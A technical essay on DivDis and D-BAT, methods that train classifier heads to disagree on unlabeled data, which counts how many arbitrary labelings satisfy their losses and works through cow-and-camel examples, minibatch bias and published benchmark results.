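# Degenerate solutions of disagreement losses on finite unlabeled data

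## How two classifiers are trained to disagree, and what counts as a real difference

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers fit it to labeled examples and hope it learns the property they intend, but more than one property may fit the examples. Suppose every labeled cow stands on grass and every labeled camel stands on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both label every picture correctly. More pictures of the same kind would not distinguish the two, because both would label those correctly too. Researchers call such data underspecified. When an unintended feature predicts the label perfectly, as the background does here, they call this a complete correlation.

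*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the source of the cows and camels example, also cites a medical case. In one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the drain used to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting drains, but it then does worse on the patients who matter most, those not yet treated. Ordinary training does not reveal this problem. It produces one classifier, which usually relies on the simplest feature available, and training several copies from different random starting points tends to produce classifiers that rely on the same feature.

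Two methods from 2022 address the problem by training classifiers to differ. They are DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn, and D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues in *Agree to Disagree*. Both need unlabeled inputs that include some exceptions to the usual pairing of features, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. Every classifier must fit the labeled examples, and an extra loss term pushes the classifiers towards different predictions on the unlabeled ones. If this works, one classifier learns to use the animal and another the background.

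The "source data" are the labeled examples, and U is the finite set of n unlabeled inputs. A "head" is any of the classifiers, whether or not it shares a network with the others, and its "labeling" of U is the list of classes it predicts for those n inputs.

A U of eight pictures is enough to follow the argument: two each of a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. One head, the background head, labels the four grass pictures "cow" and the four sand pictures "camel". The engineer wants the other head to classify the pictures by animal.

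### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis trains all its heads at once, usually two of them. They share a backbone, the large part of the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and differ only in their last layer. Write fᵢ for head i. Training minimizes

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

The term CE(fᵢ) is the cross-entropy of head i on the source data, which is the average of −ln of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. The experimenter sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most of their experiments but used values up to 1,000 on a language task.

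The middle term is the mutual information loss. For two heads it is

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σₐ Σ_b Pᵢⱼ(a, b) · ln [ Pᵢⱼ(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) · Pⱼ(b)) ]

where a and b run over the classes. Pᵢ(a) is the average, over U, of the probability that head i gives to class a. Pᵢⱼ(a, b) is the average, over U, of the product of two probabilities: the one that head i gives to class a and the one that head j gives to class b on the same input. The loss is zero exactly when Pᵢⱼ(a, b) equals Pᵢ(a) · Pⱼ(b) for every pair of classes, which is what statistical independence means. Knowing one head's answer then gives no help in guessing the other's.

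The marginal penalty R(fᵢ) is Σₐ Pᵢ(a) · ln [ Pᵢ(a) / p(a) ], where p gives the class proportions that the experimenter picks in advance, often those of the source data. Lee and colleagues treat this penalty as optional. They added it to stop heads from giving the same answer for all of U.

Each training step draws a batch of source examples and a batch from U, computes the three terms and updates all the weights with a small gradient descent step. The averages in the mutual information loss are therefore taken over one batch at a time. Lee and colleagues tracked the two heads during training on a toy problem with points in a plane. For roughly the first hundred steps, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and both heads had nearly the same boundary. After that, the mutual information fell too, and the boundaries moved apart.

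That is the "diversify" stage. In the "disambiguate" stage, a person labels the few members of U on which the heads differ most (16 by default), and DivDis keeps the head with the most correct answers.

Although the stated aim is disagreement, Lee and colleagues argue for independence because complete disagreement is no evidence of a second feature. For any head on a two-class problem, one can build an "adversary" that outputs the opposite class on every member of U. The two heads disagree completely, yet both use the same features of the input.

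### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini and colleagues went for complete disagreement anyway. D-BAT first trains a model h₁ in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains a separate network h₂ to minimize

L(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

Here L(h₂) is the average classification loss of h₂ on the source data, α is a weight, and A is the agreement loss averaged over U. With two classes, 0 and 1, its value on a single input x is

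Aₓ(h₁, h₂) = −ln [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0 on x, and likewise for the other three. The bracket has a simple meaning. Draw one class at random from each model's probabilities, independently, and it is the chance that the two draws differ.

When two heads are each 90% confident and favor opposite classes, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If they favor the same class, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the loss is −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.71. The loss grows without bound as both heads become more confident in the same class, reaching about 3.9 at 99% confidence, so a few data points on which the heads confidently agree can dominate the average.

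With more than two classes, D-BAT reduces the problem to two by keeping the class that one of the models predicts and merging the others. It penalizes a third or fourth model for agreeing with each earlier model. The weight α ranged from one millionth to 1 across experiments.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together and advise against it. They found that training was unstable, the resulting boundaries were more complicated, and the simplest solution was lost. That solution is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the wrong one. The order of training is a separate choice from the loss. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) writes both methods in a common notation and builds a sequential version of DivDis to compare the losses under the same schedule.

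The argument for training a second classifier to disagree with the first, h₁, comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies how a classifier performs on data unlike its training data. Assume that some unknown classifier is right on both the source data and the new data. Because that classifier fits the source data, the error of h₁ on the new data can be no larger than the greatest disagreement there between h₁ and any classifier that fits the source data. D-BAT's second model is an attempt to find the classifier that disagrees most. The bound is sound, but the maximum is taken over every classifier that fits the source data, so the one that reaches it need not rely on a feature that a person would recognize.

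Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the other feature in a simplified setting. Each input consists of two bits, such as color and shape, which always match in the source data and never match in the unlabeled data. The unlabeled data therefore contains only two kinds of input, and if h₁ classifies by color, an h₂ that disagrees with it on both kinds is classifying by shape. The proof does not extend to photographs, which contain far more than two bits.

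### The eight pictures under both losses

The table fixes the background head, tries four partners for it, and gives both losses on the eight pictures. Every prediction is 90% confident.

| The other head | Mutual information loss | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| gives the same answers as the background head | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| goes by the animal | 0 | 0.96 |
| gives the opposite answer on every picture | 0.22 | 0.20 |
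| answers "cow" for one picture of each animal–background pair and "camel" for its twin | 0 | 0.96 |

The two papers disagree about a head that gives the opposite answer everywhere. Lee and colleagues treat it as a worthless adversary, and the mutual information loss scores it as badly as a plain copy. Pagliardini and colleagues consider that score a mistake because two models that contradict each other on all of U are as different as they can be. They therefore call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use".

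Each side is right for some mixtures of pictures in U, but neither independence nor opposition defines a real difference. If U held only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal head would be the exact opposite of the background head, and the mutual information loss would penalize the pair we want. But in the eight pictures, a head that contradicts the background head everywhere has to call a cow on grass a camel, which no sensible second reading of the labels does.

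The head in the last row is the more serious problem. It arbitrarily separates the two pictures in each near-identical pair, yet it scores the same as the animal head on both losses. Many other arbitrary splits score equally well.

It could hardly be otherwise. Apart from the source loss, everything in either objective is a function of the probabilities that the heads give on U. Which pixels produced those probabilities does not enter, and neither does anything that a head would do with a ninth picture. Lee and colleagues make this explicit. They start from the set of all classifiers whose error on the source distribution is at most some small ε, and then treat two of them, f and g, as the same whenever f(x) = g(x) for every x in U. Each resulting group, an equivalence class, corresponds to one labeling of U. (The losses are slightly finer than this, since they also register confidence.)

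Lee and colleagues rightly see this as an advantage, because it means comparing lists of length n instead of functions on an endless space of possible images. But it also puts a head that classifies by the animal in the same group as a head that stores the right eight answers and guesses on everything else.

In practice the methods often find real features. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, altered so that the background perfectly predicts the kind of bird in the source data. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. Ordinary training reached 7.0% and DivDis reached 82.4%. D-BAT raised test accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on handwritten digits whose color and shape both predict the label in training but whose colors are random in the test set.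 An arbitrary split of the unlabeled points would not produce accuracies this high.

The disagreement loss does not favor sensible labelings of U over the others, so inductive bias steers training towards them. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture, its pretraining and its optimizer to produce some functions rather than others that fit equally well. The good results are therefore evidence about those networks on those datasets, not evidence that the objective excludes the bad solutions.

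### Degenerate solutions

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give a usable criterion for success. They suppose a set of human concepts that all match the labels on the source distribution but differ from one another on some share of the new distribution. Training succeeds to the extent that each head can be paired with a different concept and agrees with it across the whole new distribution, not just on the available unlabeled points. They also warn against "artificial" disagreement, where the heads disagree on inputs on which the concepts agree, such as a cow on grass.

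A degenerate solution is a set of heads that scores well on the training objective although their differences follow no feature that both carries over to new inputs and bears on the task. The head that splits the twins fails the first condition, because its answers apply only to eight particular pictures. A head can also meet the first condition and fail the second. If the pictures in U came from a different camera, a head could go by the background but switch its answer whenever an image has the new camera's grain. This rule carries over to new pictures from that camera, but it has no bearing on the task, because it combines the background feature with a camera detector, which nobody labeling cows could have intended.

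More unlabeled data would also affect the two examples differently. Splitting the twins relies on memorized answers for the pictures in U. The head has no such answers for new pictures of the same four kinds, and if it falls back on the background, its mutual information loss rises from 0 to 0.22 and its agreement loss from 0.96 to 1.71. As U grows, a network of fixed size can no longer memorize all the answers, and with infinite U the failure would disappear.

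The camera detector is a failure that comes from the distribution of U. It scores just as well on fresh pictures, so even an infinite U would not remove it. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this kind in D-BAT, which fails to produce diverse features when telling the unlabeled data from the source data is the easier task. A more contrived example is a head that fits the source data but classifies pictures unlike it by whether their pixel values add up to an even number. No network is likely to learn this, but neither objective rules it out.

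### What a false reading costs

People train disagreeing heads to detect when a concept is ambiguous and then settle its meaning. Arbital, an online reference site, calls the general idea "inductive ambiguity". A system trained to recognize tanks would detect that "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" all fit its examples, and a person could then say which one was intended.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman at Aligned AI built a version of this. They trained an image classifier on tanks in bright weather and empty forests in dull weather, and it classified new images by brightness. Their algorithm then produced another classifier that also fitted the labels. The two images on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly were enough to show how they differed.

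That inspection works only if the two heads disagree about something identifiable. Someone who looks at the pictures on which the background head and the twin-splitting head disagree will find a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. They may conclude that the labels are ambiguous in some subtle way they can't describe, or they may decide that there is no real ambiguity and ship the background classifier. Either way, they miss the actual ambiguity, which is whether the labels refer to the animal or the background.

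Labeling a few pictures doesn't help choose a head either. The background head classifies two of those four pictures correctly and the twin-splitting head classifies the other two correctly, so the choice depends on which picture the person happens to label. Over all eight pictures, each head is right four times, which is no better than random guessing.

Lee and colleagues prove that 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. Δ is 0.5 for the animal head against the background head on these pictures, so about 35 labels are enough for 95% certainty. This is a worst-case figure, and in some of their experiments a single well-chosen label was enough. Δ is zero for the twin-splitting head against the background head, so the bound is infinite. Labels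 would not help with that pair anyway, because choosing between heads cannot produce one that training failed to find. Benoit and colleagues call diversification the more critical of the two stages for this reason, and in their experiments they assume a perfect choice afterwards.

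## How many arbitrary labelings satisfy each loss

Eight pictures and two classes allow 2⁸ = 256 labelings, and a hundred pictures allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The animal labeling is one of them. If few others score as well on the disagreement loss, the loss rules out most of the alternatives, but if many do, finding the animal labeling depends on the network. The counts here follow by arithmetic from the published formulas, though neither Lee and colleagues nor Pagliardini and colleagues give them.

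To simplify the count, suppose every prediction is fully confident and the first head is the background head, which labels half of U "cow" and half "camel". We ignore the source loss at first because it depends only on the labeled pictures.

### Exact minimizers of the mutual information loss

Suppose the second head labels k₁ of the n/2 grass pictures and k₂ of the n/2 sand pictures "cow". The share of U that both heads label "cow" is then k₁/n. Independence requires this to equal the product of the two heads' separate "cow" shares, ½ · (k₁ + k₂)/n, which happens exactly when k₁ = k₂. The second head must therefore label the same number of pictures "cow" in each half, but they can be any pictures.

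The heads disagree on the grass pictures that the second head calls "camel" and on the sand pictures that it calls "cow", n/2 − k₁ + k₂ in all. When k₁ = k₂, that is half of U. Benoit and colleagues reach the same condition in their analysis of DivDis. The disagreements can fall on any half, so the number of minimizers is C(n, n/2), the number of ways to choose n/2 pictures out of n. For eight pictures it is C(8, 4) = 70, or 27% of all labelings. For a hundred it is C(100, 50) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁹, or 8%.

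Only six of the 70 labelings give the same label to both pictures in every near-identical pair. Two of these label every picture the same, one as "cow" and the other as "camel". Two depend only on the animal, one with the right names and one with the names swapped. The last two depend only on whether the animal and background match.

Source training can indirectly remove most of these labelings. Two of the cows in U stand on grass and two of the camels stand on sand, as in the source data. A head that has learned anything general from the source data should label those four pictures correctly. If it does, k₁ is at least 2, and k₂ is at most 2 because only the two cows on sand can still be called "cow". Independence requires k₁ = k₂, so both must be 2. The head must then call both cows on sand "cow" and both camels on grass "camel", which leaves only the animal labeling out of the original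 70.

This is the best case for DivDis, and it probably explains part of its success. But the source loss does not enforce the condition, since it includes no picture from U. The argument also depends on an even mixture, because arbitrary splits can satisfy both requirements again if U contains more exceptions than usual pairings.

Exact independence is fragile. If the background head mislabels one grass picture as sand, it splits U three to five. The second head then has zero loss only if it labels the same fraction of each group "cow", which only the two constant labelings do. The loss of the animal labeling rises from 0 to 0.034. With a hundred pictures split 49 to 51, again only the constant labelings have exactly zero loss, but a head that labels 25 of the 49 and 26 of the 51 "cow" has a loss below one ten-millionth. Since nobody trains a network to exactly zero loss, the number of labelings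 with near-zero loss matters more than the number with exactly zero.

### Coin flips come close

Nearly all labelings come close to satisfying the loss. If we label each picture in U by tossing a coin, the expected mutual information between these labels and the background head is only about 1/(2n).

The derivation is short. In each of the four combinations of answers, the gap between the joint share and the product of the separate shares has the same size, δ = |k₁ − k₂|/(2n). When the gaps are small, expanding the logarithm gives

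MI ≈ ½ Σₐ Σ_b δ² / (Pᵢ(a) · Pⱼ(b))

Each of the four products is close to ¼, so the sum is about 8δ², or 2(k₁ − k₂)²/n². k₁ and k₂ each count the "cow" results in n/2 fair tosses. Each has variance n/8, so their difference has mean zero and variance n/4. The average of (k₁ − k₂)² is therefore n/4, which makes the average sum about 2 · (n/4)/n² = 1/(2n).

At n = 100, that is 0.005 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Copying the first head's labels or flipping all of them gives the maximum score, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

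The same calculation gives the spread. The quantity 2n · MI is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, or a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. It has mean 1 and stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. For a hundred pictures, 2n is 200, so about 95% of coin-flip labelings have an MI below 0.019. Fair tosses make every labeling equally likely, so around 95% of all 1.3 × 10³⁰ labelings score under 3% of the maximum.

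Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the general form of the bias. For two independent variables with r and s categories, the mutual information computed from n samples averages about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n), although the true value is zero. Bâ drew 2,000 samples at each of several sizes from a table with four equally likely cells. The average of 2n · MI was 1.05 at n = 50, 1.02 at n = 100 and 1.00 at n = 500. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) describes the bias as well known and corrects for it by subtracting the degrees of freedom divided by 2n.

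The real second feature is no more likely than a coin-flip labeling to have the lower loss. The eight pictures were balanced by design, but an engineer who collects a hundred photographs will not get exactly 25 of each kind. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the world and equally likely to stand on grass. Animal and background will still be slightly associated in the sample by chance, and the loss of the animal labeling will have the same distribution as the loss of a coin-flip labeling.

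Even with the usual large weight, λ₁ = 10, the loss penalizes random labels very little compared with copies of the first head. The code that Lee and colleagues published averages over a two-by-two grid of head pairs in which three entries are zero, so for two heads it returns a quarter of the mutual information. Coin-flip labels on a hundred pictures then add about 0.0125 to the objective, as much as one source picture adds when the head gives 98.8% probability to its correct label. A copy of the first head adds 1.73.

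### What a minibatch can measure

DivDis computes the loss one batch at a time, so n in the formula is the batch size. The paper's list of settings doesn't include it. With 16 pictures per batch, two independent heads would have an average loss of about 1/32 ≈ 0.03. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) warns that independent variables may appear correlated when samples are few. A smaller batch reduces the computation per training step, as Lee and colleagues note, but halving the batch size doubles the average loss for independent heads.

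This is relevant to a practical objection from Pagliardini and colleagues, who argue that computing mutual information requires processing all, or at least a very large part, of the unlabeled data, whereas D-BAT's loss is a sum over single points and works on small batches.

Averaging the agreement loss over many random batches gives the agreement loss on U. Mutual information averaged this way is higher than the mutual information on U by about one over twice the batch size, no matter how many batches are averaged. This is because mutual information is a curved function of the averaged probabilities, and chance deviations in either direction raise it.

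The loss on a single batch is also a poor estimate of the loss on U. In a batch of 16 pictures, two independent heads agree on at least 12 or at most 4 about 8% of the time. If each head also splits the batch evenly, the loss is then at least 0.13, the value for two heads that actually agree on three quarters of U. *Distribution of Mutual Information from Complete and Incomplete Data* explains that a nonzero value can come from real dependence or from a small sample, and that the value alone does not indicate its accuracy.

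But training only requires updates that point the right way on average, not an accurate measurement at every step, and a copy of the first head, at about 0.69, is easy to detect even with 16 pictures. The excess of 0.03 is also nearly the same for every second head that is independent of the first and uses both classes often, so it barely pushes training from one such labeling to another. The objection is therefore too strong for tasks with two classes.

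The excess grows with the number of classes. With q classes it is about (q − 1)²/(2n), which is 0.125 for three classes and a batch of 16. For ten classes the formula gives 2.5, more than the largest possible value, ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The approximation fails here because 16 pictures cannot fill a table of 100 cells. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis only on tasks with two or three classes.

Batching cannot help single out the animal labeling. With 25 pictures of each kind, the animal labeling assigns "cow" to 25 of the 50 grass pictures and 25 of the 50 sand pictures. About 1.6 × 10²⁸ labelings do the same. A random batch is equally likely to contain any picture, so batch losses have the same distribution under all of these labelings.

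Small batches also slightly favor constant and undecided predictions. A head that predicts "cow" for everything has a loss of exactly zero in every batch, whereas the animal head's loss is 0.03. Low confidence also reduces the loss. If both heads are only 90% confident, the average excess falls to about 0.013.

### One best labeling under the agreement loss

With two classes, D-BAT's loss has exactly one optimal labeling of U, the opposite of the first head's, unless the first head is split exactly 50/50 on some point. Suppose the first head gives probability c to "cow" on some picture. The bracket in the agreement loss is then c · p₂(camel) + (1 − c) · p₂(cow). If c is above one half, even at 0.51, the bracket is largest when the second head gives "camel" probability 1. If c is exactly one half, the bracket has the same value whatever the second head predicts.

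The agreement loss is better behaved than mutual information in one respect, because far fewer labelings come close to minimizing it. With both heads 90% confident, coin-flip labels have an average agreement loss of about 0.96, far from the minimum of 0.20. For a hundred pictures, about 79 million labelings differ from the best one on at most five pictures, a much smaller number than the labelings that nearly minimize mutual information.

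The problem is that the one best labeling can be written down from the first head's answers without seeing any pictures. If the background head mistakes a shaded lawn for sand, the best second head gives the opposite of that mistaken answer. In the eight-picture example, the opposite of the background head is right about the cows on sand and the camels on grass but wrong about the other four pictures, so it matches the animal half the time, as random guessing would on average.

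The animal labeling disagrees with the background head on four of the eight pictures. At the same confidence, every labeling that disagrees on five or more has a lower loss. The table compares the counts when there are equal numbers of the four kinds of picture.

| Labelings of U | 8 pictures | 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| all | 256 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| with the lowest mutual information loss | 70 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
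| with the lowest agreement loss | 1 | 1 |
| with a lower agreement loss than the animal labeling | 93 | 5.8 × 10²⁹ |

Many labelings tie with the animal labeling under mutual information, but none scores better. Under the agreement loss, 93 of the other 255 labelings score better than it does.

As with DivDis, source training can change this result. If the second head keeps its source answers for cows on grass and camels on sand, it can lower the agreement loss only by contradicting the background head on the exceptions, which gives the animal labeling. This argument does not need an even mixture, which gives D-BAT an advantage over DivDis. But D-BAT's loss also pushes the second head to abandon those source answers, because it penalizes correct agreement on a cow on grass as heavily as any other agreement. Benoit and colleagues show in a two-dimensional model that when the unintended feature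 is right on half of U, the loss drives the second classifier all the way to the negation of the first. This holds for any weight α, even though the negation gets the source data wrong, because the logarithm makes the loss infinite for a single fully confident agreement.

Real networks are never fully confident, so α matters in practice. Pagliardini and colleagues preferred smaller values when U resembled the source data, because disagreeing too strongly there might force the second model to make errors. They chose 10⁻⁴ for the bird photographs and 10⁻⁶ for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. At such small weights, the source loss may outweigh the disagreement loss.

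### More than two classes

With more than two classes, there is no longer a single best labeling. If the classes are cow, camel and horse, a second head can disagree with "cow" by predicting "camel" or "horse". With q classes, (q − 1)ⁿ labelings of U disagree with the first head on every picture. For three classes and eight pictures, this is 2⁸ = 256 of the 6,561 possible labelings.

Whether all of these labelings are optimal depends on whether D-BAT keeps the first or the second head's predicted class when it merges the other classes. Pagliardini and colleagues report that both versions performed well. If D-BAT keeps the first head's class, and the first head gives that class more than 50% probability, the loss is lowest when the second head gives that class zero probability, however the second head divides its probability among the others. All (q − 1)ⁿ labelings therefore tie for the lowest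 loss.

The published algorithm keeps the second head's class instead. If the second head gives one class probability 1, its loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the first head's probability for that class. The loss is lowest for the class to which the first head gives the lowest probability. The optimum is therefore unique again unless several classes tie for lowest, but the margin is negligible. For example, if the first head gives "camel" 0.1% and "horse" 0.01%, their losses differ by less than 0.001. If the first head gives one class probability 1, the other q − 1 classes tie exactly, and the count is (q − 1)ⁿ under both versions.

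The two versions give different results when the first head's prediction is uncertain. Suppose it assigns 40% to "cow" and 30% each to "camel" and "horse". Merging around the first head's class gives a bracket of 0.4 if the second head predicts "camel" and 0.6 if it predicts "cow", so the loss rewards agreement. Merging around the second head's class gives 0.7 for "camel" and 0.6 for "cow", so the loss rewards disagreement, as intended.

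With many classes, labelings that satisfy the agreement loss become common. Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects on which Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT, has 65 classes. A random labeling of 100 of its pictures disagrees with a fixed first head on all of them with probability (64/65)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 21%. D-BAT's better model scored 51.1% on Office-Home, against 50.4% for ordinary training, a difference within the error bars. This result can't be attributed to the number of satisfying labelings, because nobody built a complete correlation into Office-Home, and a second head may have had little to find. D-BAT did very well on the colored digits, even though they have ten classes and so 9ⁿ minimizers.

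### A function and its negation

Lee and colleagues base their argument for independence on an "adversary", a head that contradicts another everywhere while using the same features. A mutual information loss accounts for this because its value stays the same when either head swaps its class names throughout U.

The argument shows that complete opposition is not enough, but it needs a qualification because the adversary must also fit the source data. A head that labels grass "cow" in the source pictures and "camel" in U cannot rely on the background alone. It must also use something that distinguishes the two sets of pictures, or memorize individual members of U. So an adversary that training could produce uses information beyond the background, though not information about the animal.

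To justify favoring independence, Lee and colleagues also need the claim that heads with independent predictions rely on different features. That claim is false, because two heads can fit the source labels and make independent predictions on U using only the greenness of the background. Suppose each picture's background has a greenness score between 0 and 1. The source cows all score above 0.75, the source camels all score below 0.25, and the scores in U are spread evenly over the whole range. The first head predicts "cow" above 0.5 and "camel" otherwise. The second predicts "cow" above 0.75 and between 0.25 and 0.5, and "camel" otherwise.

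Both heads fit the source data perfectly. On U, each predicts "cow" half the time and both predict "cow" a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is exactly zero, but both use only greenness. The second head does not need to memorize particular pictures, and it would disagree with the first in the same way on new ones. Anyone inspecting the disagreements would find only backgrounds of medium greenness, with cows and camels on both sides of the disagreement.

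Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the preference for independence. Their source data filled two opposite quadrants of a plane, and they considered only straight-line classifiers that fit these data. They fixed the first classifier as the horizontal line and rotated the second. Disagreement was greatest when the second line was vertical, which was the intended answer, but mutual information was lowest when it was diagonal, which blends the two features.

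The result depends on where they put the unlabeled points. They used only the two quadrants missing from the source data, where the horizontal and vertical classifiers always contradict each other and the diagonal classifier agrees with the horizontal one on half the points. They offered the test as a counterexample to a toy problem of Lee and colleagues, but in that problem the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants. The horizontal and vertical classifiers are then independent, and the vertical one has the lowest mutual information in the family.

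There is some evidence that independence separates features in practice. On a three-input version of the toy problem, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each head's predictions correlated with each input. Heads trained with DivDis tended to correlate with different inputs, while independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three. With only three inputs, though, a network has few other simple ways to make its heads independent, and it would have far more with a photograph as input.

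## Constant, undecided and wrongly proportioned predictions

The counts so far assumed that every head assigns all its probability to one class for each example. In practice, heads can spread probability across classes, and a head can lower its loss by changing those probabilities without dividing U in a new way.

### Heads that ignore the picture

DivDis's mutual information loss is zero for any head that gives the same probabilities to every picture in U. The reason is that the loss, both in the formula and in the code that Lee and colleagues print in their appendix, uses averaged products of the two heads' probabilities. Suppose the second head gives "cow" the same probability v on every picture. Then v is a constant factor in the average, so

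P₁₂(a, cow) = v · P₁(a) = P₂(cow) · P₁(a)

The same holds for "camel" with 1 − v. Every logarithm in the loss is then ln 1, so the loss is zero whatever the first head does. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) keep this loss in a single file of their code repository, *DivDis*, and use that file in all their experiments.

The head classifies every picture as a cow when v = 1 and is undecided about every picture when v = ½. In both cases, the loss is the same as for a head that has learned to detect the animal.

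An undecided head counts as independent even though it hasn't predicted anything. The averaged products are what one would expect, on average, from drawing a class at random from each head's probabilities and tabulating the draws. A draw from an undecided head is a fair coin toss, which carries no information about the other head. Labeling a hundred pictures by coin flip would give a loss of about 0.005 nats, but the undecided head's loss is zero because the code averages over all possible tosses.

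A head can lower the loss without ignoring the picture completely. For example, a copy of the background head can keep all its answers but assign them lower confidence. The table uses the eight pictures, a background head that is 90% confident, and a 50/50 prior for the marginal penalty.

| The second head | Mutual information loss | Marginal penalty | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes by the animal, 90% confident | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
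| answers "cow" on every picture, 90% confident | 0 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| gives 50% to each class on every picture | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| copies the background head's answers, 60% confident | 0.01 | 0 | 0.87 |

A copy at 90% confidence had a mutual information loss of 0.22. Lowering the copy's confidence to 60% removes about 94% of that loss without changing any of its answers. The copy at 60% even has a lower agreement loss than the animal head.

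Source training works against all of these heads, though only indirectly. It pushes a head to be nearly certain that a source picture of a cow on grass shows a cow, so a head that is undecided about the cows on grass in U must distinguish them from the ones in the source data. The source data contain no cows on sand, however, so source training doesn't push a head to be certain about these exceptions. On an evenly mixed U, a head that is certain about the usual pairings and undecided about the exceptions has a mutual information of 0.13 with a fully confident background head, compared with 0.69 for a fully confident copy and zero for the animal head. Such a head can therefore lower its mutual information by confidently classifying the exceptions by animal.

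### What the marginal penalty removes

The marginal penalty is meant to discourage constant heads. It grows as a head's average probabilities on U move away from the chosen prior. With a 50/50 prior, a head that assigns probability 1 to "cow" for every picture gets a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, multiplied by the weight λ₂.

The undecided head has zero penalty, because its average prediction is also 50/50. In general, a head that outputs the prior on every picture has zero mutual information and zero penalty, whatever the prior is. The penalty therefore addresses the collapse that Lee and colleagues had in mind, but not this one.

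Unequal classes also weaken the protection against constant heads. If the prior is 20% cows and 80% camels, a head that always answers "camel" incurs a penalty of only −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Always answering "cow" would incur a penalty of 1.61, but a head can avoid that larger penalty by collapsing to "camel" instead.

For fully confident heads, 70 labelings of the eight pictures have zero mutual information, and each calls the same number of grass pictures and sand pictures "cow". With a 50/50 prior, the penalty also requires this number to be exactly two, which leaves C(4, 2)² = 36 labelings. This removes the two constant labelings and 32 arbitrary splits. Only four of the remaining labelings treat near-identical pictures alike.

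For a hundred pictures, the penalty reduces the number of labelings from about 1.0 × 10²⁹ to C(50, 25)² ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸. Picking one labeling out of 10²⁹ takes about 96 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and the penalty supplies fewer than 3. More unlabeled data doesn't help much, because with n pictures the penalty reduces the number of labelings by a factor of only about √(πn/8). With ten thousand pictures, it supplies about 6 of the nearly 10,000 bits needed.

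A correct prior removes many more labelings when the classes are unequal. Suppose 20 of the hundred pictures show cows, half of them on grass, and the prior is 20%. A labeling with no loss must have exactly ten pictures labeled "cow" in each half, and C(50, 10)² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ labelings do. This prior supplies about 30 bits. An even prior is the least informative, since more labelings have even proportions than any others.

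These counts treat the penalty as an exact requirement, which makes it seem stricter than it is. Labels from fair coin tosses incur an average penalty of only about 1/(2n) under an even prior, or 0.005 for a hundred pictures. The mutual information term adds the same amount to their loss.

Benoit and colleagues encounter the same limitation in their two-dimensional task, where any classifier that puts half of U in each class satisfies the penalty. When U contains only exceptions, their sequential version of DivDis learns a diagonal boundary that blends the two features. This boundary divides U in half, as the correct vertical boundary does, so the penalty does not favor the correct one.

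### How much the penalty helps in practice

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis with and without the penalty on six tasks with a complete correlation, which they mark "CC". Waterbirds-CC is the altered bird dataset described earlier. The four CelebA-CC tasks use celebrity photographs and pair two attributes, such as heavy makeup and big lips. In MultiNLI-CC, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the unintended feature is the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the reported spreads.

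| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 77.5 ± 4.7 | 82.4 ± 1.9 | +4.9 |
| CelebA-CC-1 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 | −0.3 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | 69.3 ± 1.9 | 68.5 ± 1.7 | −0.8 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | 62.0 ± 2.6 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | +5.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 73.5 ± 2.6 | +6.1 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 67.6 ± 4.0 | 71.5 ± 2.5 | +3.9 |

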